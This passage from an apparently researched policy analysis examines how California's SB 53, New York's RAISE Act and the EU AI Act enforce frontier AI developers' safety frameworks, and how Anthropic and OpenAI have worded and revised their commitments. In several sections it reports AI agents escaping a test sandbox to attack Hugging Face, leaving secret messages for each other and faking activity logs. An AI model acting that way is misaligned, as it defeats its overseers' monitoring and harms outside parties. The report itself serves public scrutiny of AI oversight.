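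SB 53 does not assign any agency to interpret frameworks. If the attorney general sued, a judge would have to decide what OpenAI's rule meant, and could draw on two conflicting principles. California contract law generally resolves any remaining ambiguity against the party that wrote the text, which here is OpenAI. But courts also tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly, because people should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden, and that would favor OpenAI.

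The first principle seems to fit better, because the second protects people from unclear rules written by the state, whereas OpenAI wrote this rule itself and could have fixed it at any time. A company's unpublished intention is also of little use to readers, who have only the text. If an explanation issued on release day could settle what a framework means, a developer could change its framework without publishing the revised version and justification that SB 53 requires.

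OpenAI would have a stronger case if outsiders had found the clause unclear before the dispute. The April 2025 analysis offers slight support, since its summary of the clause ends with "probably". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode sponsored SB 53, so he is not a neutral reader, but his point that OpenAI could have updated its framework before the release is hard to answer.

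Publishing the note should still help OpenAI, because disclosing how it interpreted the rule makes it harder to call its claim of compliance dishonest. A judge might also treat a disclosed misreading as less severe than a concealed one. Under the statute, however, neither point would excuse a failure to comply.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. The question came up again after the July attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. California sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of its complaint cited other laws.

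### One framework for the statute and another for everything else

Anthropic has separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary safety policy. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, "serves as our compliance framework for SB 53" and other regulations. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* "remains our voluntary safety policy" and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law.

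OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026. It designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and the document also serves as a public summary for European purposes. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently.

Google, Meta and xAI also publish frontier safety frameworks. Section 22757.12 does not require a developer to say which of its documents is the statutory framework. If only one of a company's documents covers the ten subjects, a court could hardly treat a different document as binding.

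Separating the documents could narrow the law's reach considerably. The penalty applies when a developer fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", so Anthropic can argue that breaking a promise in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* is not a violation. OpenAI could now make the same argument about the Preparedness Framework. In February, before the Frontier Governance Framework existed, OpenAI reportedly based its defence on the meaning of the clause rather than on whether the Preparedness Framework was binding.

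The attorney general could reply that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so a voluntary policy can qualify whatever the company calls it. The attorney general could also argue that OpenAI's statutory document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment, which could make at least that appendix binding. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because the statute refers to "a" framework and both companies have made clear which one they mean.

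The ban on false statements is harder to avoid because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document, including a voluntary policy or a blog post. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have carried out a test described in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could owe a penalty for the claim even if no statute required the test.

Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping two documents, since they would probably write fewer ambitious sentences in a safety policy if each one carried a potential $1 million penalty. But with two documents, the state can most easily enforce the one in which the developer had the strongest incentive to promise little.

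### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time based on the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework describes three risk tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A fourth category, harmful manipulation, has no defined tiers yet. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations this year.

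Forlini describes OpenAI's framework as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in every category, but the framework's wording is looser. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and said that monitoring after release may address manipulation risks better than testing before it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it never promised to publish a tier for every model in every category.

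That argument is weaker for loss of control. In the framework, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of this risk and documents the results in the reports SB 53 requires. The statute separately requires those reports to summarise the assessments under the framework and their results. A report that omitted an assessment of loss of control could therefore violate the statute even if OpenAI had never promised to publish a tier.

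OpenAI can argue that it gave readers the same information about cyber offence under another name. It rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of High closely matches Tier 2 in the statutory framework. But The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers would have no rating to convert into a statutory tier for that risk.

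OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. The reply suggests OpenAI sees the newer document mainly as a description of work it does elsewhere, but under SB 53 that document creates duties of its own.

Even a successful case might cost OpenAI little. If a judge counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Counting each missing category separately would raise it to $12 million. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the earlier alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

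### New York, Illinois and California's newer measures

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. This standard did not depend on the developer's own plan, so a developer could have followed its plan exactly and still broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable.

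Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. As a result, when RAISE takes effect in January 2027, it will mainly require a company to follow its own published framework, as SB 53 does, although New York will have a dedicated oversight office and shorter deadlines for reporting incidents.

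Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits, which California's legislature considered for SB 53 and then removed. How much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to decide. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework can catch a skipped test but has no reason to object to a weak rule. If the auditor must also decide whether the safeguards are adequate, the developer is held to the auditor's judgement as well as its own framework, and would want to know what qualifies the auditor to decide.

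California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, takes a different approach. The attorney general would approve private expert bodies, and a developer could choose to have one of them certify its model. The certificate would help the developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury the model had caused. This resembles a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. The certifier would decide what counts as safe, and a developer that never applied would break no rule.

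As introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, AB 1405 would set independence rules for AI auditors, let people report misconduct and require auditors to enrol with the state. It would not by itself require a developer to hire an auditor or meet any safety standard. Developers usually choose and pay their own auditors, so this oversight would make audits under other laws more credible.

These measures all need people who know how to audit a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, in comments on a proposed framework, that third-party audits depend on evaluation methods and a system of certified assessors that do not yet exist. Until these exist, auditors may have little to measure a developer against except its own framework.

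### Why SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and death or injury results
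- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The attack clearly does not fit the first three categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories in 2025 to cover only incidents that caused harm.

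It is harder to say whether the incident fits the fourth category, which excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation, but it tested hacking ability, not whether the models would deceive OpenAI. According to Mission Local, METR later reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. If that counts as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, it would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe to qualify. METR published its findings after Snow spoke, so he judged the incident on less evidence than is now available.

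A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

The attack could still matter under other parts of the statute. A framework must address internal models that circumvent oversight, and a developer can violate its framework even if no one is injured. OpenAI stated in its May framework that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", so outside connections should normally be limited. OpenAI would answer that it did use a sandbox, which the agents defeated, and that "by default" allows exceptions. OpenAI also wrote that its risk process covers internal models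 only "in some cases", which would make a violation harder to prove.

### OpenAI's call to amend the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, it said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In a LinkedIn post, OpenAI's global affairs team called for the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (reported in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

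Such an amendment would change the design of SB 53, which currently requires OpenAI to monitor its tests only as far as the company's own framework promises. If the statute itself required monitoring, a developer could no longer avoid the duty by leaving it out of its framework or describing it vaguely. The state would have to define adequate monitoring, including how much of it developers could leave to other AI systems.

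Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could create a "moat" protecting established companies from new competitors, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary. This protection would matter less if the new duties applied only to large frontier developers, because a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue would be exempt. It would matter more if the legislature extended the duties to smaller companies, which OpenAI had warned against in 2025.

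### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override these state laws but has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. To overturn SB 53, the task force would have to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

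Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft has no legal effect and can change before it is introduced as a bill. Forlini reports that Altman also called for federal regulation in September.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance with comparable reporting standards, and a developer can then meet California's incident-reporting duty by following them. The statute also blocks cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

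A federal law's effect on companies' frameworks would depend on its wording. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier development and did not replace their rules, the frameworks would become voluntary again. States could probably still sue over false statements in them under ordinary consumer law, unless Congress overrode that too. If Congress instead copied California's design, the frameworks would remain binding, and a federal agency might replace the attorney general in deciding when to enforce them.

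## Europe: codes of practice and binding commitments

American courts decide case by case whether a company made a firm promise or only expressed a hope. The European Union wrote that distinction into consumer law with *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Under the directive, a company that breaks a code of conduct may have misled consumers if "the commitment is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The company must also have told consumers that it follows the code, and the breach must be likely to affect what they buy.

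The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on the developers of large models and provides for a voluntary code that they can use to show that they meet those duties. It also lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, turn commitments that a developer offers into obligations.

### When breaking a code misleads consumers

Under Article 6(2)(b) of the directive, the failure to comply with a commitment is itself the misleading act, so a company cannot defend itself by showing that it meant to keep the commitment.

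Article 6(2)(b) applies only to codes of conduct, which the European Union defines as agreements or sets of rules that national law does not impose but that traders undertake to follow. A joint pledge fits this definition fairly well, but a single company's safety framework fits less well because no other trader has agreed to it. Where Article 6(2)(b) does not apply, Article 6(1) still bans deceiving consumers about "the extent of the trader's commitments".

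Whether a commitment is firm depends on its wording, but the directive does not specify who must be able to verify it. A promise about internal testing would usually not qualify as verifiable if the public had to be able to check it, but many more promises would qualify if a check by a regulator with access to company records were enough.

The company must also say, in a commercial practice, that it follows the code. A commercial practice is one directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Repeating a pledge on a subscription page meets this condition, but signing it at a summit probably does not. Finally, the breach must be likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) it included the decision to enter a shop, so opening a trial account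 with a chatbot might count too.

The table applies these conditions to the Seoul pledge not to deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain, and to a sentence from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

| Condition | Seoul pledge | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a code of conduct | Probably, since many companies agreed to one text | Doubtful, since OpenAI wrote it alone |
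| Firm | Yes, once a risk passes the threshold | Mostly, though "by default" allows exceptions |
| Verifiable | Only if the company's threshold is precise enough to test | Yes, from network settings and logs |
| Company tells consumers it is bound | Not by signing alone | Not by publishing the framework alone |
| Likely to affect a consumer's decision | Hard to show for most chatbot subscribers | Easier to show for people who let an agent use their own computer |

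Neither statement clearly meets the test. The Seoul pledge comes closer, provided a developer advertises it. OpenAI's sentence would probably fit better under Article 6(1), as a claim about how the company works.

The European Union also bans some claims outright, without requiring proof that they affected a consumer's decision. These include falsely claiming to have signed a code and falsely claiming that a public body has endorsed one. A developer that advertised itself as a signatory of a safety code it had never joined would break this rule.

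Charlotte Pavillon, a legal scholar who studied how the directive and codes interact in three member states, writes that codes could advance consumer protection. But Article 6(2)(b) gives a cautious company a reason not to sign a code, or not to mention it in advertising. The directive covers only sales to consumers, so a hospital or bank that bought a model because of a code would need a different legal claim.

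### Disputes over ethical promises

National authorities and courts apply the directive. Some of the best-known disputes over companies' ethical promises ended without a ruling on whether the promise was firm. In 2010 the consumer advice centre in Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl for advertising fair working conditions at its suppliers and its membership of a scheme with a code on labour standards. Lidl agreed to withdraw the claims. In France, an investigating judge brought preliminary charges against Samsung's French subsidiary in 2019 over ethical commitments on its website, after campaigners alleged abuses in factories in Asia. An appeal court later annulled the charges on procedural grounds.

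A Dutch court did reach a judgment in *FossielVrij v. KLM* (2024), though under the general rules on misleading advertising and not the clause on codes. Campaigners challenged 19 of the airline's environmental statements, and the court found 15 of them misleading. Some were too vague about the benefit they claimed, and others presented measures such as alternative fuels and tree planting too favorably. KLM had already stopped using the statements, so the court ordered nothing further. The ruling suggests that vagueness can count against a company in Europe, whereas an American defendant would often cite vagueness to argue that a statement was puffery.

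### The British rule and the European rule on green promises

The UK kept the directive's rules when it left the EU and has since rewritten them. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair practices took effect in April 2025, still covers traders that break a code they claim to follow. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first going to court. The FTC, by contrast, usually cannot obtain a penalty for a first deception.

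The EU has gone further for environmental promises. Directive 2024/825, which member states had to apply from 27 September 2026, restricts claims about a company's future environmental performance. A company making such a claim needs clear, public and verifiable commitments, set out in a realistic plan with measurable targets, deadlines and resources. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings. Under this rule, a court could check whether a recycling goal like Coca-Cola's had a plan behind it, rather than debate whether the goal was an aspiration.

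No EU law applies the same rule to promises about AI safety, but the rule would be easy to adapt. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research specified an amount and a time limit, but no outside expert to check whether the researchers received it, so it would not have met the rule's requirements when OpenAI made it.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under Article 53, every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

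Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and evaluate it, including with adversarial tests.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the Commission's power to fine model developers.

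### What a signature on the Code of Practice does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Its commitments include writing a safety framework, reporting to the Commission on each model and meeting deadlines for reporting incidents. The deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, is five days.

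Under Article 55, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, but the Code is not a safe harbour. The Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) likewise describes the Code as a voluntary tool that neither replaces the law nor exempts anyone from it. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would give a developer more protection. Complying with one creates a legal presumption that the developer meets the duties the standard covers.

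Signing the Code still has practical benefits. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed the Code. It also promised that during the first year, which ended in August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

Signing a code of practice does not protect a company from other laws. A consumer authority can still act against misleading advertising, and an injured person can still sue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes some of those suits easier. It lets a court presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Whether Article 55 of the AI Act contains such requirements is unsettled.

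### Signatories, partial signatories and Meta

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

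Meta, which did not sign the Code, has the same legal duties as OpenAI but has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The same applies to xAI on transparency and copyright. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information, because it knows less about how they operate.

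This makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler concludes from those requests that regulators expect developers to have signed the Code or to comply with all three chapters "another way". He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he has seen the process from their side.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluations but does not mention outside experts, and the Act's preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". The Code sets a firmer expectation of outside testing, with exceptions. If the Commission fined Meta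 for relying on its own testers, Meta could argue that the Commission was enforcing a document Meta had refused to sign.

A second voluntary code covers the labelling of AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by early August, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). As with the first code, the underlying duties, here the labelling duties in Article 50 of the Act, apply whether or not a company has signed.

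### How an offer becomes an obligation

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. An offer from a developer can become binding in five steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92.
3. Under Article 93(2), it may start a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests any measures.
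4. During that dialogue, the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk.
5. The Commission can adopt a decision under Article 93(3) that makes the commitments binding and declares that there are "no further grounds for action".

The first two steps usually give the developer its reason to make an offer, though they are not strict preconditions. Without an offer, the Commission can use Article 93(1), reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93* page, to request measures that the developer did not choose, including withdrawing the model from the market.

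Article 93(1)(a) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and representatives in the EU, but not with the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can still fine a developer for breaching Article 55 without such an evaluation.

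According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the commitments procedure covers only models with systemic risk and only measures that reduce that risk. A developer therefore cannot use it to settle a copyright dispute.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the procedure to one in EU competition law, where a company offers to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case. In 2009 Microsoft made a binding commitment of this kind to show Windows users a screen offering a choice of web browsers. It left the screen out of an update for more than a year, by what it called a technical error, and in 2013 the Commission fined it €561 million. The Commission had to prove only that Microsoft had broken its commitment, not the original competition case.

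### Commitments and fines

It is less clear that the Commission could do the same under the AI Act. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage governs for any company with more than €500 million in turnover. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- breaking the relevant provisions of the Act
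- failing to comply with a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

The list does not explicitly include breaking a binding commitment. The Commission could argue that the third item covers it, but Article 93 distinguishes measures the Commission requests from commitments a developer offers. A developer facing a large fine would raise this distinction.

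*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules the European Commission adopted in July, provides a safer path. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the developer breaks its binding commitments, if the developer supplied misleading information, or if the systemic risk has changed significantly. It would still have to prove one of the four grounds in Article 101, so these commitments are weaker than Microsoft's unless the courts read the third ground broadly.

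Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine, both binding ones and those made in a code of practice. The article does not specify whether they raise or lower the amount, but a developer that had kept its commitments could more reasonably ask for a reduction than one that had ignored them. The Code can therefore affect the size of a fine, even though breaking it is not a separate ground for one.

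The July rules also give the Commission powers that strengthen its negotiating position. Before formal proceedings begin, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market if the case is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. For an evaluation, it can demand access to source code and model weights, and tell the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. It normally has five years to impose a fine, and inviting a developer to a structured dialogue restarts that period, so the developer gains little by prolonging the talks.

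### Requests for information since August 2026

According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions covered outside testing and how developers monitor their models after release.

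These requests turn a company's account of its own safety practices into a statement with legal consequences, though they do not establish that anyone broke the law. A developer can keep its public framework vague, but a misleading answer to the AI Office can lead to a fine even if the underlying practice was lawful.

dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. Virkkunen told the news agency that executives' warnings about AI might be partly marketing, but that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is close to the argument the American nonprofits are making under California law, though she was speaking in an interview and not announcing a legal position.

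On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Commission officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the first incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. By November, Virkkunen was less satisfied. She told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report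 incidents is of little use when developers are unaware of them.

Enforcement also depends on the Commission's ability to check what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, considers that far too few. The newspaper also reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export controls, which a European regulation cannot override.

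### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The July attack on Hugging Face happened during testing, and it is disputed whether the AI Act covers testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market". Benifei and three other members of the Parliament argue that the exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected when a test goes wrong. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson, replied that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

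The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The reference to development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The developers' best argument is that Article 2(8) is an exclusion from the whole regulation, and that Article 55 can still cover the development of new versions of a model already on sale. The answer may therefore depend on which models each test involved and whether European customers could already use them.

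The Commission may soon have to argue the point. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

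If proceedings open, either company could offer to settle the matter under Article 93. For example, OpenAI could commit to continuous human monitoring of its most dangerous cyber tests, a duty that a California judge might also impose by injunction. The Commission could make that commitment binding without deciding whether Article 2(8) had covered the original test, which would leave that question open for the next developer. OpenAI would avoid a finding against it, but the Commission could hold it to a specific duty rather than a general assurance.

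## How companies word, revise and withdraw commitments

OpenAI would negotiate any commitment it offered the Commission under Article 93. A developer writes its safety policy alone, however, so it decides how binding each promise is and when to change it.

### How wording limits a promise

Seven drafting choices largely determine how much a developer has promised. The examples in the table come from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adopted in July 2026, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's announcement of the separate framework it wrote for regulators.

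| Drafting choice | Example | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Anthropic "will publish" regular risk reports, but will only "work toward" comprehensive outside review of them | How fast to move towards outside review |
| Trigger | OpenAI arranges outside tests "if we deem that a deployment warrants deeper testing" | Whether the duty ever begins |
| Threshold | Anthropic's research threshold includes models that could "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers | When a model is that capable |
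| Named safeguard | Anthropic will keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Fairly little, because the earlier filters are a fixed point of comparison |
| Exception for competitors | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if a rival is careless | Whether to use the exception |
| Right to amend | OpenAI "will update the Frontier Governance Framework accordingly" as models and rules change | When to change it, and in which direction |
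| Denial of obligation | Anthropic's published safety goals are "not hard commitments" | Whether to meet the goals |

A firmly worded commitment may constrain a company very little if the company also defines its terms. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model whose cyber abilities reach Critical, the highest level. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

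In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because of what its model Astra might be able to do, and kept many Astra and cyber research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical only on 1 September, and also described the safeguards that the rating required. Because the rating and the safeguards arrived together, OpenAI could argue that the clause's mandatory halt ended as soon as it began. The August pause fits better with a softer passage in the framework, which calls for additional safeguards once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

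Commitments that name a safeguard help outsiders most, because an investigator can look for that safeguard. OpenAI lists many possible safeguards in an appendix but adds that readers should not treat the examples as "a definitive checklist", so failing to use one is not in itself a breach.

Saying that a goal is not binding can defeat a contract claim, but it does not protect a company that makes false reports about the goal. Anthropic says it will "openly grade" its progress on its safety goals. If it gave itself a passing grade for work it had not done, the grade would be a false statement of fact, even if the goal was not binding.

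### Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of precautions that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The company classified its existing models as ASL-2. It promised to pause if its models outgrew its precautions, and to define each new level before training models at the level below.

| Version | On pausing | On defining the next level |
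|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when precautions fall behind | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | "decided not to maintain" the promise; will review its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
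| 3.0, February 2026 | Will delay if it is clearly ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or to match careful competitors | No fixed lists of controls for future levels, which it calls "overly rigid" |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.0, but "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | As in 3.0, with a revised threshold for automated research |

Anthropic's original promise to pause was unusually concrete. The company also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, which someone with access to its budgets could have checked. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe, but only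 after consulting governments.

Anthropic first dropped its promise to define levels in advance, saying in March 2025 that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into discrete levels. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 precautions.

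Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had not published the detailed ASL-4 warning signs it promised in 2023. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that changes follow a defined process and need the board's approval. The company also said its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

Anthropic has the stronger argument on whether it breached the commitment, because it had withdrawn the promise two months before the release. The criticism that it did not give clear notice of the change is harder to answer. According to Obsolete, the main version history did not flag the change, and readers had to open a linked PDF showing the edits to find it. The changelog in the current policy does record it.

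Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, so other developers were unlikely to face the same limits.
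- A single company might be unable to meet the stricter levels. For example, researchers at RAND, a think tank, had described their highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept its policy's old structure and defined the higher levels so that it could easily meet them, but said this would undermine the policy's spirit. In the revised policy, it argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had rejected a similar argument in 2023, when it wrote in a footnote to the first version that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous too.

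### What critics made of version 3.0

Williams and Freund, two researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A public promise to pause had made going ahead more damaging to its reputation. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would weaken theirs without adopting Anthropic's new reports.

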